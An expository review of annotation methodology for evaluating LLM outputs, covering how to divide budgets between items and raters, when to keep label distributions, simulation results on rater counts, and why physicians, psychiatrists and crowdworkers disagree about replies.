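| 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

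These numbers are often smaller than the panel sizes given by the Spearman–Brown formula, because that formula is for getting a reliable score on each item. With *r* = 0.3, a reliability of 0.8 takes ten annotators. If the shop wants only the average over all replies, and a reply costs no more than a label, two annotators are enough.

The pilot can also be smaller. The 50-reply pilot in the previous section narrowed the panel size only to between 3 and 16 members. For estimating the average, the same pilot narrows the best K to between 2 and 4 if a reply costs four times as much as a label.

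Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, applied the same formula to programming tests, where an LLM may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems, with two prompts. The variance within problems was about 0.28 times the variance between them. For a typical model, even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by at most 14%, and five runs per problem would be the best choice only if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as a run. People who score the same reply often vary more than this, so the case for repeated labels is stronger than for repeated runs.

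*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that, with a fixed budget, asking a model every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that added new questions first. That plan also varied the prompt's wording once there were no new questions left to add, which may explain part of the difference.

The formula assumes that the items are a sample from a larger set, such as all the emails the shop will receive. If the shop cares only about the 100 replies it already has, differences between replies cause no sampling error. The shop can then improve the estimate only by collecting more labels on those replies.

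The best K may also change when the shop compares two LLMs on the same emails. An angry email may lower both models' scores, and this effect cancels out when the shop subtracts one score from the other. *V*<sub>b</sub> is then the variance of the difference between the two replies' true scores, which may be much smaller than the variance of either model's scores and so make the best K larger. But if the same annotator scores both replies, that person's leniency cancels out too, which reduces *V*<sub>w</sub>. A pilot should therefore measure the variances of the differences.

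The formula also applies only to averages. Homan and colleagues found in simulations that adding items works better than adding raters when a comparison counts the items each model wins, but that adding raters works better for metrics that use the spread of labels.

### Long outputs

Collecting the request, running the LLM and writing a reference answer are item costs in the formula, because the project pays for them once per output. Reading is a label cost if every annotator must read the whole text. In that case, longer outputs raise the label cost, though not necessarily the item cost, and this lowers the best K.

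*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) had experts read and rank three LLM-written research reports at a time. Each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes at about $31 an hour, or roughly $25. Although the experts agreed only 55% of the time, for comparing the systems overall the next $25 would usually be better spent on a new question than on a second ranking of the same reports. If preparing a question and its three reports cost $5, a fifth of the cost of a ranking, a second ranking would be worthwhile only if the variance within items were more than ten times the variance between them. *ReportLogic* (2026), which had annotators assess the logic of long reports, paid a similar amount, about $28 per annotated instance.

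Extra labels are more worthwhile when experts also have to create the tasks. *GDPval* uses tasks that take a professional seven hours on average, and each task went through at least three human reviews. If preparing an item takes about seven times as long as the hour or so that a comparison takes, and the two variances are equal, K is √7, or between 2 and 3. *GDPval* used three graders per document. Once the tasks exist, testing another model on them adds little item cost, but the number of tasks is fixed, so any remaining money can go only to more labels or more outputs for the same tasks.

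An annotator who has read a long report can answer many questions about it, which reduces the reading time per label. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), annotators checked 12 reports against 3,695 criteria in total, or about 308 per report. Two people labelled each criterion independently, and a third settled disagreements.

However, criteria from one report are not independent evidence about a model, since a report based on a bad source may fail dozens of them. Aliaga and Ren give the standard correction, which divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of observations per cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With 308 criteria per report and a correlation of 0.05, the 3,695 criteria would carry about as much information about the model's average as 226 independent ones. A team that wants to know how well a model writes reports in general would probably learn more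 from labeling a thirteenth report than from collecting a third label for each criterion in the first twelve.

Better reading instructions can also reduce the need for repeated labels. *LongEval* (2023) had people judge whether long summaries were faithful to their sources. When they judged smaller units, such as single clauses, the standard deviation between annotators' scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8. That reduces the variance within items by a factor of about 7.4, and the best K by a factor of about 2.7 if costs stay the same. A project that needed eight annotators per summary could then use three.

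## Ten or more raters and the full spread of opinion

Suppose ten customers judge two of the shop's replies. All ten accept the first, while six accept the second and four reject it. A majority vote labels both replies acceptable, even though the second would annoy many more people.

Some researchers therefore keep the label distribution, the share of annotators who chose each category, and score models by how closely they match it. Small panels estimate that distribution poorly. If 20% of customers would reject a reply, a panel of three will accept it unanimously 51% of the time, a panel of five 33%, and a panel of ten 11%.

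### The case for keeping the disagreement

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked crowdworkers which relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. When a sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, every worker chose "treats". Workers split over another sentence, which only implied that antibiotics treat typhus. It reported that people used DDT against the insects that carry the disease when antibiotics were scarce. Aroyo and Welty treated such splits as information about the sentence and gave each sentence a clarity score, which reduced a program's penalty for errors on sentences that people also found unclear.

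Aroyo and Welty also doubt that detailed guidelines help. They found that increasingly precise rules removed disagreement without improving quality. One older project told annotators to treat geographical relations as permanent, so they had to record Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington even though the sentence was about her getting away from it. The shop could likewise remove disagreement without improving its labels by ruling that any reply containing "sorry" is polite.

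Aroyo and Welty had 10, 20 and 30 people label the same 30 sentences to see how many are needed to capture the distribution of answers. The overall distribution looked the same with 20 people as with 30, but different with 10. In further experiments it stabilized at 15 people, a number they expect to vary by subject.

In *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that only one side can be right. Plank accepts a single correct label where people overwhelmingly agree, such as on whether a picture contains a bird. A single label makes less sense when the question is whether a comment is toxic, or whether "I'm just mad at my agent" means yes or no in reply to someone asking if everything is OK. Plank also points out that many researchers who train models on varied labels still test them against one label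 per item. Such a test can't measure whether a model has learned the variation.

Cabitza, Campagner and Basile call this approach perspectivism in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. In the weak version, a project collects many labels but may still merge them. In the strong version, it keeps them all through training and testing. The paper recommends at least 12 raters for questions with two categories, so that a majority can be statistically significant. By a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, a ten-to-two vote is significant, but even a unanimous vote among five raters is not (*p* = 0.06).

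They argue that a majority label may represent hardly anyone. In a study where 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them. But ordinary mistakes could produce the same figure. If each radiologist were right 85% of the time, with independent errors, the majority would be right on over 99% of images and each radiologist would match it on about 85%. Their other example, on recognising emotions, is harder to explain by mistakes, since raters matched the majority less than half the time on average.

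Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge that hiring many raters is expensive, especially in medicine, that most machine-learning methods are designed for one label per item, and that a model is harder to validate without a single correct answer.

Hiring more people doesn't guarantee that the labels will show the real spread of opinion either. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and argues that common practice still treats disagreement as noise. It cites annotators who say that clients frown on subjective answers and refuse to pay for labels that depart from the instructions. If twenty annotators are all guessing what the client wants, they will disagree less than the public would.

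### Opinions mixed with mistakes

A label distribution contains errors as well as opinions. If each of ten raters presses the wrong key 5% of the time, a reply they all consider fine will get at least one rejection 40% of the time. Some of the spread also comes from inconsistent raters, like the crowdworkers who changed their own labels after two weeks.

Plank calls separating errors from real variation an important challenge. Even Aroyo and Welty removed workers as low quality if they consistently disagreed with the crowd and with every other worker. This catches people who click at random, but it could also remove the only person in the group with an unusual background.

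The distribution is also a poor target when the question has a factual answer. If eight of ten annotators accept the reply that promises 60 days to return a coat, that 80% is the share who haven't heard about the new policy. An automated judge should reject the reply every time.

### A simulated contest between two models

To find out how many raters a test of this kind needs, Pandita and colleagues built a simulator. It compares two models that assign labels, such as two automated judges, and works in five steps:

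1. The researchers fit a probability model to a real dataset and use it to create N simulated items. Each item has its own category probabilities, such as 70% "safe", 20% "unsafe" and 10% "unsure".
2. They draw K human labels for each item at those probabilities.
3. Model A also answers K times per item, with the same probabilities. It is as good a match for the human labels as a second group of people would be.
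4. Model B answers K times too, but noise disturbs its probabilities. The researchers set the amount of noise, and more noise makes B worse.
5. They score both models against the human labels and calculate a *p*-value, the probability that two equally good models would differ this much by luck.

Since A really is better, a good test should give a low *p*-value. The researchers looked for the smallest budget that brought it to 0.05 or less, trying budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels and values of K from 1 to 500. They scored the models in four ways:

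- **Accuracy** is the share of items on which the model's most common answer matches the most common human label.
- **Total variation** is the distance between two label distributions, found by adding up the differences between the shares and halving the sum. If 60% of people and 80% of a model's answers accept a reply, the distance is 0.2.
- **Wins** counts the items on which one model comes closer to the human labels than the other.
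- **KL divergence** also compares distributions, but heavily penalises a model that almost never gives an answer many people gave. If 60% of people accept a reply, a model that accepts it 80% of the time scores 0.10, and one that accepts it 99% of the time scores 1.18. Total variation rises only from 0.20 to 0.39.

The preprint gives these smallest sufficient budgets, in labels, for a noise level of 0.3:

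| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation | Wins | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES: safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (K = 1) | 500 (K = 80) | 1,000 (K = 20) | 1,000 (K = 300) |
| Toxicity: social media comments | 2,500 (K = 1) | 1,000 (K = 120) | 2,500 (K = 1) | 1,000 (K = 200) |
| D3code: offensiveness across 21 countries | 2,500 (K = 2) | 1,000 (K = 140) | 2,500 (K = 60) | 1,000 (K = 100) |
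| JobsQ1: tweets about work, 5 categories | 250 (K = 1) | 250 (K = 40) | 250 (K = 1) | 250 (K = 1) |
| JobsQ3: tweets about work, 12 categories | 500 (K = 100) | 250 (K = 240) | 500 (K = 80) | 500 (K = 500) |

The table lists the K with the lowest *p*-value at each budget, so a smaller K may also have passed. The budgets also go up in large steps, from 1,000 to 2,500, so the true minimum budget may be well below the figure shown.

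In the version published in March 2026, Pandita and colleagues kept their main findings that a budget of 1,000 labels or fewer was enough on every dataset for at least one metric, and that the smallest sufficient budget almost always had K above 10. These findings depend heavily on total variation, which needed the fewest labels on every dataset, sometimes tied with other metrics. Teams that score models by accuracy shouldn't take the findings as advice to hire more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty, two of the researchers, write in their summary that practitioners "often need more than 10 raters per item", but they also recommend more items over more raters when the goal is to match the majority vote.

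### Why accuracy favours single labels

For accuracy, the best K was 1 or 2 on four of the five datasets. This agrees with Dorner and Hardt's theorem, but for a different reason. Repeated labels can eliminate the difference between the models in the simulation, whereas in the theorem, where each classifier gives one fixed answer per item, they help too little to justify their price.

Suppose 70% of people accept a reply. Model A also accepts it 70% of the time, but the noise has lowered model B's rate to 60%. With one human label and one answer from each model, A matches the label 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) and B matches it 54% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). With hundreds of labels and hundreds of answers from each model, the majority accepts the reply in all three groups. Comparing majorities therefore gives both models 100% on this reply, although A's answers reflect public opinion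 more accurately.

The best K for accuracy also depends on the number of categories. When Pandita and colleagues ran the simulator on invented data in which one category was more common than the rest, the best K rose from 1 with two categories to 10 with five and 80 with twelve. Dorner and Hardt had suspected that repeated labels might become competitive with more than two categories, and the JobsQ3 result is consistent with that. The case for single labels is therefore strongest for pass/fail questions.

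### Why distances between distributions need more raters

Suppose that 60% of people accept a reply. Model A accepts it 60% of the time and model B 80% of the time, so their true total variation distances from public opinion are 0 and 0.20. The next table gives the average distance a test would measure for each model with K human labels and K answers from each model.

| K | Distance measured for A | Distance measured for B |
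|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 80 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

With 80 raters, A is clearly closer to public opinion than B, but with five it seems almost as far away, because small samples from the same distribution often differ.

With one label, B even appears closer than A, because a model that exaggerates the majority view matches individual people more often than one that reproduces the full spread. If all the shop's replies were like this one, single labels would favour the wrong model, however many replies the shop labelled. Anyone who wants a judge to reproduce the spread of opinion therefore needs repeated labels on at least some items.

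A larger K doesn't always help, though. In one set of simulations on the Toxicity data, each with 2,500 labels, A beat B on total variation 86% of the time with K = 1, 77% with K = 25, and 87% with K = 250, so going from one rater per comment to 25 made the test worse. (Noise can push B's shares towards the majority or away from it, and with B at 40% in the example above, single labels would favour A.) Accuracy became a worse test as K rose, with A ahead 86% of the time at K = 1 but only 23% at K = 250. At K = 250, 2,500 labels cover only ten comments, so many of the remaining simulations were probably ties.

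The best K for total variation also depends on what the team wants to learn. With 500 labels on DICES, the *p*-value was lowest at K = 80, but the confidence interval was narrowest at K = 7. A team that wants to estimate how far apart two judges are might therefore use seven raters on each of 71 conversations rather than 80 raters on each of six.

Other work on label distributions supports panels smaller than 80. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, found that models trained on label distributions matched them only slightly better with more than about 10 annotators per item, but needed 20 to 50 to learn which items people disagree about.

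### Simulations with rating scales

Homan and colleagues, an overlapping team, found that five to ten responses per item are often too few, as noted earlier. They simulated numerical ratings instead of categories. Each item has an average rating and a spread. Model A draws its ratings from the same distribution as the human raters, while random noise shifts model B's average on each item up or down.

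The number of labels needed varied widely between datasets. At a noise level of 0.1, separating the models by mean absolute error (the average gap between a model's mean rating and the human mean) took 2,000 labels on the Toxicity data, 10,000 on user–chatbot conversations that experts had labelled for abuse, and 100,000 on tweets about Brexit. In all three cases the best K was 100, the highest value in the study's tables. But on one hate-speech dataset, 4,000 labels were enough with K = 10, and when the noise was doubled, 200 labels were enough with one per item.

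Homan and colleagues also explain why counting wins favours more items over more raters. Small changes in an item's score often don't change which system wins that item, so extra raters do little to stabilise the result. However, at the same noise level, the best K for wins was still 100 on six of the seven individual datasets.

The way a team analyses its labels also affects how many it needs. Many statistical tests begin by averaging the labels on each item, which discards the spread. Homan and colleagues instead resampled the items and then the individual responses within each item. On the Toxicity data, this method detected the difference between the models with fewer responses than the standard tests needed.

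These simulations cover models that give ratings, but many teams want to compare LLMs whose replies are rated by people. Homan and colleagues describe how to adapt the method by simulating the ratings each LLM's replies receive and comparing those directly, but they don't report results for this version. For a simple comparison of average scores, the earlier formula for dividing a budget between items and labels is a more direct guide.

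### Six conversations

With 500 labels and K = 80, the DICES test covers about six conversations. The JobsQ3 result for KL divergence is based on a single tweet, with 500 labels at K = 500. A test this small can be statistically significant in the simulator because the simulated items differ only in their probabilities, and B has the same kind of noise on all of them.

Real models often have weaknesses in particular areas. Suppose a judge handles most conversations well but does very badly on medical questions, which make up 5% of the total. A sample of six conversations has a 74% chance of containing no medical questions, and in that case even eighty opinions on each conversation wouldn't reveal the weakness. The chance of missing the topic falls below 3% with 71 conversations and is practically zero with 500.

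Evidence from outside the simulator, including the translators' ratings in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, also favours covering more items, but none of it tests whether a model matches a label distribution. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in LLMs' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. That figure comes from repeated calls to models, so it may not carry over to human labels.

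Pandita and colleagues have not checked their recommendations against newly collected labels because they could not afford to buy several datasets with more annotations than they needed. They also used only one kind of noise and say that trying others is important. A model that is wrong in the same direction on every item, or only on one topic, could require a different K.

The Toxicity and Jobs datasets behind the simulations also have only five labels per item, so results for panels of 100 or more depend on the fitted probability model. Homan and colleagues treat every response as independent, as if no one rated more than one item. In practice the same 80 people would probably rate all six conversations, and an unusually strict group would be strict about all of them. The follow-up paper, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and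 colleagues, 2026), models the annotators themselves to address their differing biases and opinions.

Two raters per reply are enough if the shop only wants to know how divided its customers are overall, so 500 labels can cover 250 replies. Two customers chosen at random will never differ over a reply that everyone accepts, and will differ 48% of the time over one that 60% accept. The share of replies on which two raters differ therefore estimates the average division. The shop needs larger panels to find out which replies divide people and by how much. Even ten raters give only a rough answer for one reply. If six of them accept it, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all customers who would accept it runs from about 31% to 83%. If 48 of 80 raters accept it, the interval runs from about 49% to 70%.

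## How often people agree about LLM outputs, and why they differ

Panels that take a majority vote treat disagreement as error, while researchers who collect ten or more labels per item treat much of it as useful information. Which approach is right depends on how often people disagree about LLM outputs and why.

### Measured rates

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, an LLM trained on human preferences, gives an early figure. Contractors ranked four to nine replies to each request, and those who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group, who produced no training data, to see whether other people would like the results. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, even though only the first group had passed a screening test.

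*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Its 58 human judges, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six LLMs. On the first part of each question, two judges agreed 63% of the time with tie votes included and 81% with them excluded.

*GDPval* calculates its 71% agreement between professionals differently. A vote for the LLM's document scores 1, a tie scores 0.5 and a vote for the human's document scores 0. Agreement is 1 minus the gap between two experts' scores, so a tie and a vote for either document count as half agreement. The share of identical answers may therefore be lower than 71%. When other experts reviewed GPT-5 documents that had lost to a human's, 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5's document.

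Agreement rates reported in 2026 vary widely. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour by LLMs, three pairs of annotators each judged whether 30 replies broke a given rule and agreed 88.9% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases when judging whether a reply met a medical criterion. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators judged each reply, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the replies.

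| Dataset | Options | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, with ties | First answer, second answer, tie | 63% | 0.45 |
| MT-Bench, without ties | First answer, second answer | 81% | 0.62 |
| GDPval | LLM's document, human's document, tie | 71%, with half credit | 0.42 at most |
| HealthBench | Criterion met, not met | 77.5% | 0.36 |
| EUDAIMONIA | Rule broken, not broken | 88.9% | 0.76 |

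The last column assumes that random MT-Bench judges would choose each option equally often. The HealthBench figure uses the physicians' actual label frequencies.

HealthBench has higher raw agreement than MT-Bench with ties, but lower agreement after correcting for chance. Physicians mark 77% of the HealthBench criteria as met, so two physicians labelling at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Two MT-Bench judges choosing at random would agree only a third of the time.

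Counting only unanimous items lowers the figure further. If five annotators each independently pick the most popular answer 76% of the time, all five will pick it on only about 25% of items, although any two will agree on about 60%.

Agreement also depends on which items are labeled. In GDPval, it was highest for the weakest LLMs, whose documents experts could easily tell from a professional's. Some of that agreement is due to chance. Experts preferred GPT-4o's document to the professional's only 12.5% of the time, and two people voting at random in those proportions would match on 78% of comparisons, ignoring ties. If a team later tests a much better LLM, its annotators may therefore agree less even if they work just as carefully.

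Agreement can vary widely within a single field. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from LLMs. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for how much the replies soothed the user and 0.69 (confidence interval 0.39 to 0.85) for how much they reframed the problem. Clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reached a reliability of about 0.77. But in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 LLM replies about mental health, and their intraclass correlations were only 0.09 to 0.30.

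### What divides physicians

HealthBench is the largest of these sources on why people differ. Its physicians checked replies to medical questions against criteria such as whether the reply asked for missing context, referred emergencies or expressed uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one reply.

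They used a statistical model to divide the variance in the labels between three sources:

| Source | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Which physician gave the label | 2.4% |
| Which of the 34 criteria it was about | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The first row shows that physicians differed little in overall strictness. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. The second row mostly reflects how replies meet some criteria more often than others, which isn't disagreement. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

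The remaining 81.8% includes real differences between replies that physicians agree about, as well as disagreement, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no separate term for the case. They attribute the remainder to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and to each physician's inconsistency from one moment to the next.

The kappa of 0.36 means that roughly 36% of the variance comes from differences between cases, since for categories, kappa is the counterpart of the intraclass correlation. The criterion accounts for about 16 percentage points of that, and differences between replies account for the other 20 or so. Subtracting this 36% and the physicians' strictness leaves about 60% of the variance as disagreement over particular cases. That is less than 81.8%, but still far more than strictness can explain.

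Borgohain and Mariathas looked for features that would predict these disagreements and found few. Physicians disagreed slightly more about criteria that called for a value judgement. No two medical specialties differed reliably. A program given the text of the question, the reply and the criterion predicted disagreement no better than guessing.

Disagreement peaked on replies of middling quality. Physicians split on 1.9% of cases when a reply had met more than 94% of its checks, and on 38.5% when it had met fewer than half. Part of this pattern comes from how quality was measured, because Borgohain and Mariathas estimated it from the same physicians' labels. When two physicians split, their labels average 50%, which makes the reply look middling. The effect remained when quality was estimated without the label in question, but quality then explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

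### Missing information and medical uncertainty

In a separate group judgement, physicians had already classified the uncertainty in the question for 8,526 of the cases. Some questions lacked context or had ambiguous wording, which the person asking could have fixed. Others involved only medical uncertainty that more detail wouldn't resolve.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases with disagreement | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
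|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds are the share of cases with disagreement divided by the share without, so a 2.55-fold increase in the odds means that the rate of disagreement roughly doubled. The confidence interval for genuine uncertainty, 0.82 to 1.25, is consistent with a modest effect in either direction.

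Physicians didn't disagree more when medicine had no clear answer, possibly because they were judging the reply rather than the medical question. If nobody knows which of two treatments is better, physicians can still agree that the reply should say so. They disagreed least about criteria on expressing uncertainty (19.2% of cases) and most about those on seeking context (30.0%).

This suggests that a benchmark could reduce disagreement by adding the patient's age, symptoms or medication to the questions. But the evidence is a correlation, because nobody filled in the missing details in the same questions. The classification also explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would probably remain.

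### What two graders per case cannot show

In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases had exactly two physician graders. When those two disagree, their labels can't show whether one holds an unusual view or physicians in general are divided.

Two very different situations would produce the observed disagreement rate of 22.5%. Physicians could be split 87% to 13% on every case, or they could be unanimous on 55% of cases and evenly divided on the other 45%. Collecting ten grades per case would distinguish these situations. In the first, most votes would be lopsided, such as nine to one, while in the second they would be either unanimous or close to even.

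More graders still wouldn't show whether physicians hold different views or are each inconsistent, because no physician graded the same case twice. A physician who rejects a reply today may accept it next month, just as the pathologists changed their minds about borderline biopsies. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that such inconsistency might make up 20% to 40% of the unexplained variance, but they have no repeated labels to test this. A buyer needs to know which it is, because averaging several labels is enough if each physician is inconsistent, but if physicians hold firm, differing views, the profession needs to choose between them or report both.

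### Why people prefer different replies

Many disagreements about replies from general-purpose LLMs concern taste more than correctness. Zhang and colleagues measured how often annotators disagreed in two preference datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of 10,000 pairs of replies, and in HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored the replies in each of 12,000 pairs. The researchers counted a pair as divergent if annotators disagreed about which reply was better, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divergent.

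They then read samples of the divergent pairs and classified the causes. The shares add up to more than 100% because one pair can have several causes.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request had more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
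| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the LLM said it was able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complied and the other refused | 5% | 4% |
| Both replies refused, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in a reply | 14% | 24% |

When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one reply had 356 words and the other had 53. Either could be better, depending on how much the reader wants to know. When another user told the LLM to pretend to be a database server, it described itself as a server in one reply and printed a command prompt in the other, and both are reasonable ways to interpret the request.

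Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. The examples support this, but the researchers assigned the causes themselves, and when three of them classified the same pairs, their kappa was only about 0.6. They also worked with existing labels, so they couldn't check whether an annotator who chose the short reply would choose it again. The replies in a pair may clearly differ in length even when an annotator chose carelessly.

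Mistakes in a reply also differ from the other causes of disagreement. If one annotator overlooks a false claim, a second check can catch it. If both annotators notice the claim but disagree about how much it matters, they need a rule about which mistakes are serious.

### Background and professional standards

People's backgrounds can make their judgements differ in predictable ways. Jafari and colleagues note that demographic factors predicted disagreement in DICES, the chatbot safety dataset used for some of the simulations in the previous section. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites similar findings for social media. For example, annotators who aren't Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Across eight countries, people differed greatly over how harmful sexually explicit language was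 but agreed that support for mass murder was very harmful.

OpenAI's contractors differed less. The InstructGPT researchers divided them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the annotators they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. But all the contractors worked on the same project under the same instructions, so we can't infer much from this about how the public would differ.

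Professional training doesn't guarantee a common standard either. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues spent 90 minutes going through the five-point scales together and discussing practice ratings, then rated replies from four LLMs on eight aspects. They agreed least on whether a reply was clear about the LLM's limits as an AI, with an intraclass correlation of 0.09. On this aspect, psychiatrist A's ratings averaged 3.8 and psychiatrist C's averaged 2.1.

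Interviews showed that C gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, which is why C gave 92% of the replies a 2. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A scored 4.

Krippendorff's alpha for this aspect was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as systematic disagreement. Alpha can be negative because one annotator is stricter than another, even if they don't have opposite preferences. If A gave every reply a 4 and C gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about −1, because their labels would differ on every reply, while two labels drawn at random from the whole pool would differ only about half the time.

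Jafari and colleagues also found more disagreement about replies to suicidal users than about replies concerning ADHD. The average deviation between psychiatrists was 0.60 points for the suicide replies and 0.46 for the ADHD replies, a small difference (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26). Disagreement also varied by LLM: the psychiatrists disagreed most about GPT-5 when rating limits, but most about Grok-4 when rating empathy. A pilot with one LLM's replies may therefore give a poor estimate of how many annotators another LLM's replies will need.

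The psychiatrists' results look very different from HealthBench's, where differences in raters' strictness hardly mattered. One likely reason is that HealthBench asked whether a reply met a specific criterion, while the psychiatrists had to judge how much of a broad quality each reply had. The study of chatbots and suicide risk found a reliability of 0.77, which also suggests that clinicians can agree in this field. But the studies used different scales and replies, so they don't show which difference explains the results.

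### Scores and preferences

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested whether people agree more when they choose between replies than when they score them. They used 720 items from data published by Anthropic, each a conversation with two possible replies. For each item, two of their 33 annotators, all students on a graduate course, judged the replies in both formats at different times. In one format they scored each reply from 1 to 5, and in the other they said which reply was better and whether by a little or a lot.

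| Measure of agreement | Scores | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa on the full scale | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same answer about which reply is better, if either | 54% | 59% |
| Weighted kappa on which reply is better | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Labels that differ by three points or more | 9.8% | 13% |

Neither preferences nor scores were clearly better, which is evidence against the common belief that preferences are more reliable, at least for students who received no definition of quality.

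However, students disagreed about mostly different items in the two formats. How far two students differed on an item in one format correlated at only 0.2 with how far they differed on it in the other. A student's own scores and preferences favored the same reply 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different students agreed within one format.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the format than on the item. That may be too strong. The students didn't repeat either format, so the comparison can't separate the effect of changing the question from ordinary inconsistency, which was considerable among the crowdworkers who relabelled items after two weeks. With only two labels per item, chance also strongly affects which items look divisive. A fairer comparison would have several students label each item twice in the same format.

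### Whose standard the instructions ask for

Röttger and colleagues distinguish prescriptive labelling instructions, under which annotators apply one standard whether or not they agree with it, from descriptive ones, under which annotators give their own views. The shop would use prescriptive instructions to ask whether a reply follows the refund policy, and descriptive ones to ask whether the annotator would be happy to receive it.

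The two kinds call for different responses to disagreement. If annotators disagree about whether a reply follows the policy, either someone has misapplied the policy or it has a gap, and the shop should find out which. If they disagree about whether they would be happy with the reply, the shop has learned something about its customers. A low kappa in that case reflects how subjective the question is and shouldn't be treated as a sign of poor work.

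Röttger and colleagues warn that many projects choose neither. If the shop asks for "good" replies without saying whose standard to use, some annotators will apply what they think the shop wants and others their own taste, so the labels will describe neither the shop's policy nor public opinion.

Their experiment measured how much instructions can change agreement. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

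| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Telling people to apply a standard made no difference to agreement when they received only a short definition. Detailed guidelines raised agreement by about 20 percentage points and nearly quadrupled kappa.

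Guidelines can have a similar effect on judgements of LLM replies. In *LMUnit* (2024), annotators who only chose between two replies had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.04, barely better than chance. Another group first checked both replies against four to eight specific tests that experienced annotators had written for each request, and their choices had a kappa of 0.52. This group picked the reply that passed more tests 89% of the time.

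Neither experiment shows that the more consistent labels were better. Annotators who follow the same list will tend to agree even if the list omits something users care about. Aroyo and Welty raised this objection to detailed guidelines, and it is serious when the shop wants to know what customers think. It matters less when the shop wants to enforce its own policy, because the policy then defines the right answer, although someone who understands the product still has to write that policy well.

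A prescriptive instruction could probably settle the psychiatrists' argument over AI disclaimers by asking only whether a reply states that it comes from an AI. A and C could both answer that reliably, though they may well still disagree about what chatbots ought to do. Jafari and colleagues describe their argument as a conflict of values that better measurement can't remove. The developer would then have to decide whether to require such a statement, instead of leaving that decision implicit in an average.

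### What more annotators can average out

*Beyond Consensus* separates random variation from systematic variation, which follows a pattern a model could learn. Adding annotators is a good way to remove random variation, such as independent slips and misreadings.

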